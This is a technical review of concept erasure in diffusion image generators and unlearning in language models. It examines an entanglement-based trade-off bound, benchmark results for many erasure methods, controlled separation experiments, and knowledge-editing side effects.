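The argument concerns the cross-attention output of the middle block in Stable Diffusion's denoising network, halfway through denoising. For each prompt $p$, Wang and colleagues average this output over all positions in the image to get a single vector, $\Phi_\theta(p)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights.

The **activation region** of a concept is the set of these vectors for all prompts that make the model draw the concept. The region for "horse" includes the vector for "a jockey at the racetrack" if that prompt produces a horse. Wang and colleagues then widen each region to take in every point within a distance $\rho$. With $R_c$ as the widened region of concept $c$, and $u$ as the target, the **entanglement coefficient** is

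$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c\neq u} R_c\big)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}$$

This is the fraction of the target region's volume that other concepts' regions also cover. It is 0 if no other region overlaps the target region and 1 if other regions cover all of it.

An erasure is **ε-robust** if no prompt, including prompts that don't name the target, makes the edited model draw the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. An edit achieves **γ-preservation** if it changes the activations for other concepts' prompts by less than $\gamma$ on average, with every other concept weighted equally. So $\gamma$ doesn't measure how many pictures the edit spoils.

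### From overlap to a lower bound

The derivation rests on two assumptions. The smoothness assumption is that a small change in the activation can change the probability of drawing a concept only slightly. If $g(\theta,p)$ is the probability that the model draws the target from prompt $p$, and $\hat\theta$ stands for the edited weights, then for some constant $L$

$$|g(\theta,p)-g(\hat\theta,p)| \le L\,\lVert\Phi_\theta(p)-\Phi_{\hat\theta}(p)\rVert$$

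The same limit applies to two different prompts in one model. The minimum-displacement assumption is that a robust erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least a distance $\Delta > 0$.

The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Before the edit, a horse prompt produces a horse with probability 1, and afterwards with probability $\varepsilon$ at most. By smoothness, its activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
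2. Other concepts cover a share $\kappa$ of the horse region. Wang and colleagues infer that at least a share $\kappa$ of other concepts' prompts have activations in that region, and that these move at least as far.
3. The average movement for other concepts is therefore at least $\kappa$ times that distance:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

For example, if $L$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, erasing a target with a $\kappa$ of 0.8 forces an average movement of at least 3.8, compared with at least 0.95 for a target with a $\kappa$ of 0.2. Perfect erasure and perfect preservation cannot occur together when $\kappa$ is above zero.

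### Gaps in the proof

The weakest point is the inference in step 2, which Wang and colleagues state as a separate regularity assumption. The step requires a share of other concepts' prompts, but $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, and the two can be very different. In their evaluation, "horse" has seven neighbours among 64 other concepts, and they report negligible overlap with the rest. Even if every prompt for those seven neighbours fell inside the horse region, that would be 11% of the other concepts' prompts. Their estimate of $\kappa$ for "horse" is 0.81, so the bound would be at least seven times too high.

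Averaging over neighbours alone would reduce the mismatch, but someone would still have to measure how many of the neighbours' prompts fall in the horse region. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, Wang and colleagues compared ten concepts with one another and estimated $\kappa$ as 0.72 for "horse" but 0 for "pony", "donkey" and "deer". Differences in radius between concepts may explain part of this gap, but overlap measured from the target's side is clearly a poor guide to overlap measured from the neighbour's.

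The proof has another gap where it widens the regions. It establishes a minimum movement for activations that produce horses, then extends that minimum "by continuity" to every point within $\rho$ of them, but a continuous change can shrink to nothing over that distance. Under the smoothness assumption, if one prompt always produces a horse and another never does, their activations must be at least $1/L$ apart. Wang and colleagues measured $L$ as about 0.174, which makes this distance about 5.7. Lowering the probability of a horse to 5% would require a movement of about 5.5. The assumptions therefore allow an edit that moves the activations for horse prompts without moving those for donkey prompts.

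An edit could also act outside the chosen layer. Suppose a developer changes only later layers, so that the model stops drawing horses but the activation in the middle block stays the same. No finite $L$ can satisfy the smoothness assumption for this edit, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The same is true of an edit that takes effect only in the second half of denoising. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some information bypasses the middle block and treat $L$ as a constant for the whole network, but this doesn't help when the measured movement is zero.

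One of their own results suggests the problem is real. SEOT, a method that adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation, caused no measurable movement at a later layer they measured directly. Yet after SEOT erased "castle", the classifier found no castle in 98% of the images. They also estimated $L$ by varying prompts in the unedited model, whereas the proof compares the unedited model with an edited one.

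Still, the argument describes common methods fairly well. Wang and colleagues measured six fine-tuning methods that erased "horse". All six moved activations for horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units, and moved activations for ponies, donkeys and deer further than those for castles and cars. The argument gives a plausible reason why such edits spread, but it doesn't prove that every possible edit must.

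### What the estimated κ measures

Nobody can compute the volume of these regions directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from the same 50 prompts per concept that they use to find neighbours. The prompts for different concepts differ only in the concept's name. The estimate, $\hat\kappa$, is the share of the target's 50 activations that lie within a certain radius of any neighbour's activation. The radius is the median distance between pairs of the target's activations.

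A donkey therefore counts as overlapping with a horse if the two are as close as a typical pair of horses in different scenes. This standard is generous, since the templates are shared and a horse and a donkey could pass it partly because they appear in the same scene.

The values also depend on the step and layer at which they are measured. For "castle", $\hat\kappa$ was 0.77 at step 10 of 50, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. Across six layers, it ranged from 0 to 0.39. The ranking of the five main targets was more stable than the values, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on the ranking.

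A high $\hat\kappa$ may also reflect overlap between a concept and its own subtypes. Mares alone cover 78% of the sampled horse activations. Adding ponies raises this to 81%, and the other five neighbours add nothing. The only neighbours that are not horses are donkeys, which cover 41%, zebras (30%) and mules (22%). For these three together, $\hat\kappa$ is between 0.41 and 0.81.

### Thirteen methods, five targets

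To test the trade-off, Wang and colleagues erased "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen methods. They then generated images from prompts that named the target, only hinted at it with words such as "jockey" and "saddle", named its neighbours, or named unrelated controls.

Several of the methods were designed to protect other concepts. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUST, which repeatedly identifies the cross-attention weights that most affect the target and fine-tunes only those. CPE trains small added modules and penalises changes to other concepts. The table gives averages over the five targets, except for SAeUron, which has no result for "castle".

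| Method | Type of edit | Target erased | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | Adjusts the prompt's embedding | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning of selected weights | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EraseDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | Fine-tuning of added modules | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
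| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SAFREE | Filters the prompt's embedding | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| SAeUron | Switches off sparse-autoencoder features | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Steers each denoising step | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning of selected weights | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | Repeated closed-form edits | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
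| STEREO | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

No method exceeded both 90% erasure and 80% neighbour preservation. TRUST came fairly close, while UCE preserved the most but left the target in about a fifth of the images. (The results for STEREO's individual targets average 98.5% erasure, so the 99.8% may be an error, but this makes no difference to the comparison.)

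After SEOT, 24.5% of prompts that only hinted at the target still produced it, compared with 3.5% after STEREO and 0.5% after Safe Latent Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion also preserved far more neighbours than STEREO did, so robust erasure does not necessarily require as much damage to neighbours as STEREO caused.

These results are hard to interpret because some of the neighbours are subtypes of the target concept. An edit that removed every dog and nothing else would score 0% for neighbour preservation on "dog". Equally precise edits would score 43% on "horse", where three of the seven neighbours should survive, and 80% on "cat", where kittens should disappear but lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs should remain. The choice of neighbours is therefore partly why no method exceeded both thresholds.

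The same problem affects the apparent successes. Wang and colleagues later added five targets, including "snake". ESD erased 97.9% of snakes and preserved 81.3% of the neighbours, which they count as a clean erasure. But all seven neighbours are snakes, such as pythons and cobras, so the edited model could still draw most kinds of snake. The results for "castle" are more convincing because neighbours such as palaces and cathedrals are not castles. SEOT erased 98.0% of castles and preserved 98.2% of the neighbours, while AdvUnlearn erased 100% and preserved 83.1%.

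Some settings also put the methods at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues ran UCE without its main protection, a list of concepts to preserve. They included breeds among the terms for SAFREE to suppress, so some of the neighbours it lost were deliberate targets. The comparison therefore does not show how well these methods could protect neighbours that a developer had named in advance.

### Does damage rise with κ?

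According to the theorem, erasing a target with a higher $\kappa$ should cause more damage at the same strength of erasure. The next table shows how well three of the methods preserved neighbours, and how far STEREO moved the neighbours' activations.

| Target | $\hat\kappa$ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD | Movement under STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 75.9 |
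| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60% | 72.4% | 87.4% | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81% | 63.1% | 93.5% | 257.0 |

With STEREO and AdvUnlearn, preservation falls in the predicted order. With ESD, it is highest for "dog", the most entangled target, perhaps because ESD erased only 75% of dogs. The choice of method also matters more than $\hat\kappa$, since STEREO preserved fewer of the castle's neighbours than AdvUnlearn preserved of the dog's.

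Another possible explanation for the trend is that, as $\hat\kappa$ rises, more of the neighbours are subtypes of the erased concept and ought to disappear with it. The neighbours of "dog", which has the highest $\hat\kappa$, are all dogs, while those of "castle", which has the lowest, are mostly distinct buildings.

**Working the bound with the measurements.** Rearranging the bound as an equality gives the value of $L$ at which STEREO would sit exactly on it. With $\varepsilon$ at about 0.035, this is

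$$L = \frac{0.27\times 0.965}{75.9}\approx 0.0034 \ \text{(castle)}\qquad L = \frac{0.89\times 0.965}{257.0}\approx 0.0033\ \text{(dog)}$$

The values for all five targets differ by only 7.8%, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that STEREO operates close to the bound. But they infer $L$ from the same movements that the bound is supposed to explain, so the calculation tests only whether movement rises in proportion to $\hat\kappa$. The four animals have similar movements and similar $\hat\kappa$, which leaves only the comparison between the animals and the castle. The animals' neighbours moved about 3.2 times as far as the castle's, and the animals' average $\hat\kappa$ is about 3.0 times as high.

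Even this agreement depends on combining movements from a later layer with $\hat\kappa$ values from the middle block. Wang and colleagues also report $\hat\kappa$ at the later layer, where it is 0.39 for "castle", 0.36 for "cat", 0.61 for "horse", 0.91 for "bear" and 0.76 for "dog". With these values, $L$ ranges from 0.0015 for "cat" to 0.0050 for "castle", so the concepts no longer share a common constant. The rank correlation between $\hat\kappa$ and movement also falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

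We can roughly check the bound using the separately measured $L$ of 0.174, which comes from the middle block. For STEREO and "horse", the bound then requires an average movement of at least about 4.3. At that block, STEREO moved neighbours by about 9.0 and controls by 2.1. If the seven neighbours moved by 9.0 and the other 57 concepts by 2.1, the average would be about 2.9, which is below the bound. This could be because $\kappa$ overstates the share of other concepts' prompts in the horse region. The true $L$ could also be larger than the measured one, which would lower the bound.

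Wang and colleagues also tested four methods on "snake", "fish", "tree", "butterfly" and "car". Average preservation again fell as $\hat\kappa$ rose, but only from 65.0% for "snake" ($\hat\kappa$ of 0.37) to 58.8% for "car" (0.83). Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. After SalUn erased "butterfly", the classifier recognised the requested concept in only 0.9% of all neighbour and control images, down from 36.0%, yet the reported preservation is 73.1% for neighbours and 93.9% for controls.

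### Newer generators and untested concepts

Wang and colleagues also erased three targets from SDXL and FLUX with ESD. In the table, $\hat\kappa$ is for SDXL only.

| Target | $\hat\kappa$ | SDXL: erased | SDXL: neighbours | FLUX: erased | FLUX: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% | 83% | 37.8% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% | 85% | 40.5% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% | 78% | 35.6% |

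Preservation on SDXL follows the order of $\hat\kappa$, as predicted. But "cat" and "castle" also exceed both thresholds that no method exceeded on average in Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD, an early and simple method, scored well on both measures even with a $\hat\kappa$ of 0.65 or 0.72. These results don't include prompts that only hint at the target, so the erasure may not have been robust.

On FLUX, the damage was much greater, with neighbour preservation falling to about 40% or less while controls stayed above 95%. The result for "castle" is the clearest evidence of real collateral damage, because most of its neighbours are not castles. Wang and colleagues could not test whether $\kappa$ explains the damage. FLUX processes text and image together and has no equivalent of the cross-attention layer they used, and a substitute measure gave values near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots.

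Wang and colleagues tested erasure only on objects, not on artistic styles, real people or harmful content, which developers most often want to erase. They suggest that similar trade-offs may arise in language models, but did not test any.

### Methods that claim precise erasure

Several papers from 2026 claim that their methods erase concepts precisely. Their results would contradict Wang and colleagues only if the tests included close neighbours and prompts that don't name the target. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), which introduces one of these methods, points out that most benchmarks barely test similar but distinct concepts.

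In their own tests of TRUST, Mansi and colleagues erased nudity and measured preservation mainly on everyday scenes from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Image quality hardly changed (FID rose by 0.016), and prompts optimised against the edited model recovered nudity at most 1.2% of the time. The low recovery rate is strong evidence of robust erasure, but everyday scenes are not close neighbours of nudity. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, TRUST preserved neighbours much less well than controls.

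Mansi and colleagues also found signs that erasing a concept damages related ones. Without a training term for preserving other concepts, erasing "dog" degraded images of cats but not mountains. Even with that term, erasing Van Gogh's style lowered the score for drawing the other things in a prompt from 0.93 to 0.82. The losses were mostly in flowers, trees and other subjects he often painted.

SurgUn makes a stronger claim to precision and comes with more relevant tests. Ranjan, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Forgetting is Competition*. It trains the model to associate the target's name with 100 unrelated "distractor" concepts, such as candles and cheese, by minimising

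$$\log \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta(p)-\epsilon_d\rVert^2-\log \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta(p)-\epsilon_u\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_\theta(p)$ is the noise the model predicts for the target's prompt, $\epsilon_d$ is the noise that would lead to a distractor, and $\epsilon_u$ is the noise that would lead to the target. Training moves the prediction toward the distractors and away from the target.

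SurgUn changes only one attention block, which the researchers chose by trying each candidate. Most blocks could suppress the target concept, but few did so without harming others. For objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the middle block worked best. Wang and colleagues measured overlap in this same block.

Ranjan and colleagues tested SurgUn by erasing "cat", using prompts from EraseBench. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP then recognised no cats, kittens or tabbies, and recognised British Shorthairs in 15% of the images meant to show them. It still recognised lynxes in 85%, tigers in 93% and panthers in 81%. This is close to an ideal erasure, and the test correctly counts the loss of kittens as a success. Results were worse on SANA, a newer generator, where panthers were recognised in 60% of images.

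However, the researchers had also used "cat" as one of three objects for tuning SurgUn, so this is not an independent test. They also selected the best training checkpoint for each target, which raised the average score for retained concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 74% to 87.5%.

SurgUn did no better than some older methods on another test of related concepts. After erasing targets such as "church" and "English springer" from Stable Diffusion 1.5, it preserved 83% of related concepts on average, compared with 85% for UCE and 37% for ESD. On SDXL, SurgUn preserved 91%. Its tests with adversarial prompts cover only nudity and violence. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, these prompts still recovered nudity 17% to 19% of the time, and the researchers did not report how well the same edited models drew the concepts closest to nudity.

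In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased two flowers and two dog breeds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested other flowers and breeds. None of these neighbours was a subtype of an erased concept, so every loss was collateral damage. Their method, NLCE, weakens the target's directions in the cross-attention layers and strengthens those of its neighbours. It then blanks out any parts of the image where traces of the target remain.

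| Target | NLCE: erased | NLCE: others preserved | UCE: erased | UCE: others preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 100% | 82.1% | 100% | 61.6% |
| Camellia | 88% | 84.2% | 68% | 58.2% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 84% | 79.1% | 96% | 49.1% |
| Bluetick hound | 100% | 75.9% | 100% | 56.7% |

NLCE preserved many more related concepts than UCE. Both NLCE and AGE, which replaces a target with a close relative, reduce damage considerably by taking neighbours into account. But NLCE still lost about a fifth of the related concepts, and only "Alpine sea holly" passed both thresholds from the thirteen-method comparison.

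NLCE's stated goal is also narrower than ε-robust erasure, because it covers only prompts that contain the target's name. A model that meets this goal might still draw a camellia when a prompt describes one without naming it. A fairer test of precise erasure would evaluate the same edited model on both the neighbours Shi and colleagues chose and the indirect prompts Wang and colleagues used.

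## Controlled tests of shared structure as the cause

Wang and colleagues compared different targets within the same image generator. But dogs and castles differ in more ways than how much their activations overlap with those of other concepts, so comparing them can't show that overlap causes the damage. A stronger test would remove the same target, with the same method, from networks that differ in how much structure the target shares with other knowledge. One recent experiment on language models comes close to this.

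### Training models to keep biology apart

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia articles. The training procedure separated biology from other subjects to a different degree in each model. The researchers then made every model unlearn biology in the same ways.

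They controlled the separation with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) as a way of removing capabilities. It refines the technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Before training, the researchers reserve a small part of each of the model's 16 layers for biology: one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 feed-forward units. A topic classifier then labels the articles, and the training program treats them in three ways:

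1. For a biology article, the model predicts the next words with all its parameters. The program computes the gradient as usual but sets it to zero outside the reserved part, so only the reserved part changes.
2. For a random 10% of the other articles, the program switches off the reserved part before the model makes its predictions. The model learns to handle these subjects without it, and only the other parameters change.
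3. The remaining 90% of the other articles train the whole model in the ordinary way.

The first rule keeps biology out of the general parameters, and the second stops other subjects from depending on the reserved ones. The separation is incomplete because biology articles still rely on the general parameters for grammar and everyday knowledge, and most other articles still change the reserved parameters.

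The method can tolerate some labelling mistakes. The classifier may miss a lot of the biology in an article about a disease, but once a model has begun to store biology in the reserved part, unlabelled biology tends to end up there too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in small models trained on English and Spanish stories, with a part reserved for Spanish. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

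Wybitul and colleagues varied the degree of separation by using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They did not scatter the SGTM steps through training, because even a few scattered steps would have produced a lot of separation.

They checked the result by sampling 1,024 texts from each subject area and averaging the model's final-layer activations over each text. This gave one cloud of points for biology and another for everything else. By three measures of the distance between the clouds, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall into two groups of three, with biology more separated in one group than in the other.

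### Unlearning biology from all six

The researchers tested RMU and two other unlearning methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) makes biology text less probable, especially the words that the model predicts most confidently, while continuing to train it on other text. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathrm{CE}(\theta;\text{retain})-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

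Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the model's error on the retain set, $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights before and after unlearning, $|\theta|$ is the number of weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. WDR moves the weights as far as possible from their original values without harming performance on the retain set. The formula uses no biology text, and the model loses its knowledge of biology because nothing in the formula protects it.

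Wybitul and colleagues measured damage as a rise in loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token. The six models had different losses before unlearning, so the researchers measured each model's rise from its own starting loss. They then compared the models at equal forgetting, when each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. A rise of 0.4 means that the typical correct token in a biology article has lost about a third of its probability.

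The table compares the damage in the more separated models with the damage in the model that had no SGTM training.

| Method | Damage to distant subjects | Damage to nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
| WDR | 1.3 times lower, within the margin of error | Lower, within the margin of error |

The evidence is strongest for WGA, where the six models split into the same two groups as they did on the measures of separation. With RMU, the relative difference is just as large, but the damage was only about a hundredth of what WDR caused. The model with 20% SGTM steps also did about as well under RMU as the more separated ones, which the shared-structure explanation doesn't predict. WDR may show a weaker effect because it moves all the weights, regardless of where the model stores biology.

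The nearby subjects, which are the closest equivalent here to an image generator's neighbouring concepts, were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. No unlearning method had any text from these subjects to protect, and unlearning damaged them more than distant subjects. Training with SGTM had also separated them from biology, by about two-thirds as much as it separated distant subjects. The fourfold difference under WGA is therefore good evidence that separation protects neighbours, at least with that method. Under RMU, the damage was too small for the researchers to rank the models. Whether separation protects neighbours under RMU therefore remains an important gap, because RMU's forerunner reduced Zephyr-7B to guessing on ordinary virology questions.

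### What else the training changed

All six models learned from the same articles, and the same unlearning methods were applied to the same forget set. Differences in wording, in how often a subject appears or in how hard it is to learn therefore can't explain the results, though they might in a comparison between different targets.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may alter other properties of a model. One obvious candidate is localization, meaning how much of the network the biology knowledge occupies. SGTM both separates biology from other subjects and confines it to a small set of parameters. Unlearning might have fewer side effects because the knowledge is compact, even if its representations still resembled those of other subjects. This hardly matters for a broad claim about shared structure, since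 knowledge in reserved parameters shares fewer parameters with other subjects by definition. It does matter for predicting damage from activations, because the experiment can't distinguish the effect of separate activations from that of separate parameters.

The models also started with different losses, so the same rise of 0.4 may not mean equal forgetting. If the more separated models had learned less biology before unlearning, that rise would mean they lost a larger share of it. The researchers repeated the unlearning with five random seeds but trained only one model for each level of SGTM, so chance differences between models may explain an exception such as the 20% model under RMU.

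The researchers describe their experiment as the first direct test of the idea. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) had made a related comparison of networks before and after grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later. A measure of similarity between the representations of the forget and retain data fell from 0.459 before grokking to 0.129 after it, and the grokked networks unlearned with less interference. But grokked networks also generalise better, so separation was not the only thing that changed. SGTM controls separation more directly, and the two results agree.

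### Why ordinary models can have similar ripple curves

Rinberg and colleagues found nearly identical ripple curves across base models. This seems to contradict the idea that entanglement causes the damage, since one might then expect the curves to differ.

They need not differ if the models are about equally entangled. Llama, Mistral and Yi have similar architectures and were trained on large collections of ordinary text, and nothing in that training separated biology from other subjects as SGTM does. Wybitul and colleagues' own models show how this could happen. The three least separated models had different amounts of SGTM training but gave similar results under WGA. The damage fell clearly only in models that were much more separated.

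The choice of method also has a much larger effect than the model's structure. On the same six models, switching from WDR to RMU reduced the damage to distant subjects about a hundredfold, while switching to a more separated model reduced it at most about fourfold. The method's effect could easily hide the effect of small differences in entanglement between ordinary models. So the two findings are compatible, because the method can determine most of the difference between curves in practice even though the model's structure also affects the damage.

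This is only a possible explanation. Researchers could test it by measuring how separate hazardous biology is from other subjects in the models that Rinberg and colleagues used. Running RippleBench on SGTM models would be a more direct test, but the existing SGTM models are too small for it. Shilov and colleagues used loss instead of WMDP for the same reason.

### Edits that distort a learned structure

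Wybitul and colleagues varied the separation between whole subjects and measured the effect on the model's behavior. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, examined how one edit affects the internal structure that represents related facts. They used an artificial world so that they would know exactly what that structure was.

The world has 2,048 entities, which the researchers arranged in three different random circles. Each fact gives the entity that is one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another entity in one of the circles. This makes 24 relations and 49,152 facts. The facts within a circle constrain one another. For example, if B is one place clockwise from A, then A is one place anticlockwise from B.

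Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts. It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts in each circle and did almost as well on facts held out of training that follow from their opposites. When the researchers plotted the model's activations for the entities, the points formed a ring in the same order as the circle, so the model had apparently learned the arrangement as well as the separate facts.

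The researchers then used ROME to give one entity a false neighbour, between one and four places away from the true one. They measured distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities in the model's activations before and after the edit:

$$R=\frac{\lVert D_*-D_\varnothing\rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing\rVert_F}$$

$D_\varnothing$ and $D_*$ are the tables of distances before and after the edit, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The next table gives the distortion and the percentage-point change in recall. ROME received facts from a second circle to protect, but no information about the third.

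| Distance between old and new answer | Distortion | Edited circle | Protected circle | Third circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 1.8 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| 2 places | 21.9 | −67.0 | −66.7 | −67.0 |
| 3 places | 26.2 | −77.1 | −75.5 | −76.1 |
| 4 places | 27.9 | −77.9 | −75.4 | −77.9 |

Moving a neighbour by one place did little harm, but moving it by two made the model lose most of the facts it had learned. Some facts near the edited entity should change with it, but they are too few to explain a loss of 67 points. Nishi and colleagues call this damage "representation shattering". Even edits that corrected facts the model had learned wrongly lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, distortion of the model's representations accounted for 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

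However, recall fell about as much in the two unedited circles as in the edited one. This is a general decline, as with STEREO and "horse" in Stable Diffusion, and does not support the idea that edits mainly harm close relatives. A likely reason is the model's small size. Its activations have only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, so an edit can hardly avoid affecting other facts.

Separate activations did not protect the unedited circles either. In the second layer, the model's activations formed a separate cluster for each circle. But every entity belongs to all three circles, and ROME changed the first layer, which all three use. Two kinds of knowledge can look separate in one part of a network and still depend on the same weights in another.

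Nishi and colleagues argue that varying the edit's distance comes close to intervening on the structure itself, and so provides strong evidence of a causal link, though not a formal proof. A simpler explanation is that a larger edit could cause both the distortion and the lost accuracy, without either causing the other. A more distant answer requires a larger change to the value that ROME writes, and the algebra of such edits implies that a larger change disturbs every overlapping value more. The sudden jump between one place and two suggests that the effect is more abrupt than a proportional one, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

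Results from other editing methods weaken the link between distortion and accuracy. With MEMIT, distortion in the edited circle stayed roughly level (8.6 at two places, 9.3 at three and 8.8 at four), but recall in the third circle kept falling, to 52, 64 and then 70 points below its original level. At four places, ROME caused over three times as much distortion as MEMIT but only a slightly larger drop in recall (78 points).

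Language models also represent the months of the year as a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the months into Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight months after January is September, but the edits changed the model's answer to August, July or June. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring lost its shape and the more the model's score fell on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam. The ring also became more distorted in Mamba 2.8B, a non-transformer language model, but the researchers could not run the exam on that model.

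Another experiment tested a structure that is not a circle. ROME edits to GPT-2 XL moved each of 25 European cities to another country. Moving a city to the country furthest from its original one in the model's activations caused on average 15% more distortion than moving it to the closest. The pattern therefore carries over to ordinary models, but the effect was modest in this test, and the collapse in the small transformer is a poor guide to what one edit does in a large one.

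### When shared weights do not spread an edit

An edit to one output does not have to change another output that depends on the same weights. In some models that both write text and draw pictures, a language model reads the prompt and passes its activations to an image generator, so the same layers serve both kinds of output. If a developer edits such a model to complete "the color of the apple is" with "blue", it might also start to draw blue apples.

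Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* with UniKE, a benchmark of 2,971 edits. About a third of the edits change a visible property of an object, such as its colour or material, and the rest change a relation, such as a person's occupation or a building's location. The image prompts mention neither the old answer nor the new one. A separate vision-language model judges whether each image shows the new fact.

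The researchers applied MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET (another method that rewrites feed-forward layers) to three models. Edits succeeded far more often in text than in pictures. The highest success rate for text was 92%, for AlphaEdit on relations in OmniGen2, where 13% of the pictures showed the new relation. The highest rate for pictures was 18.5%, for PMET on all edits in BLIP3o-4B, where 76% of the text edits succeeded.

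The table shows the results for PMET. "Fact stated first" means the edited model wrote out the information it had about the subject before drawing, and the researchers added this text to the prompt. The last two columns show how much the signal reaching the image generator changed direction, measured as one minus the cosine similarity.

| Model | New answer in text | New fact in picture | In picture, fact stated first | Change in signal | Change in signal, fact stated first |
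|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 28.3% | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 19.3% | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 11.4% | 16.0% | 0.018 | 0.092 |

The changes in the signal to the image generator suggest why the pictures rarely follow the text. A small change in the activations can change a written answer, because it only has to make a different next word the most likely one. To change the picture, the edit has to alter the signal in a way that makes the generator draw a blue apple, but in all three models the edit alone hardly changed the signal's direction.

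Gao and colleagues attribute much of the edit's loss in Ovis-U1 to a fixed matrix between the language model and the image generator, which compresses 4,096 numbers into 1,536. After a PMET edit, the matrix kept 34.8% of the squared size of the change, close to the 37.5% (1,536/4,096) expected for a change in a random direction. Inside the image generator, the change stayed nearly the same size from layer to layer, so the loss must happen earlier.

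The matrix is probably not the main cause, though. Before the language model's output reached the matrix, the edit had changed it by only 7.8% of its size in Ovis-U1, compared with 53% in BLIP3o-4B and 26% in OmniGen2. The reported relative change after the matrix is 7.7%, though this figure may be for a different editing method. If the two figures are comparable, the matrix shrank the edit and the ordinary signal by about the same proportion.

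Edits to BLIP3o-4B changed the language model's output the most, yet more than four in five pictures still failed to show the new fact. A large change in that output is therefore not enough to make the new fact appear in the picture.

Putting the fact into words helped most in Ovis-U1, where it nearly tripled the share of correct pictures. Once written, the fact reaches the generator in the same way as any other description in a prompt. For instance, after an edit gave peacocks a floral pattern, Ovis-U1 wrote that the plumage had flowers, leaves and vines, and then drew it that way. Across the three models, a larger increase in the signal went with a larger gain in correct pictures. But three models are few, and any extra text would change the signal somewhat, even without an edit.

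Some of the failures have nothing to do with pictures. After PMET edits, the models stated the new fact only 52% to 54% of the time when they had to write out what they knew. Text success also fell by about 70% when the prompt was a sentence placing the object in a realistic scene instead of a direct question about it. The picture prompts also use different wording from the edited sentence, so many edits probably failed because of the usual sensitivity to wording. Some facts are also hard to draw. The models did worst with shapes and with who created something, and a picture rarely shows the creator.

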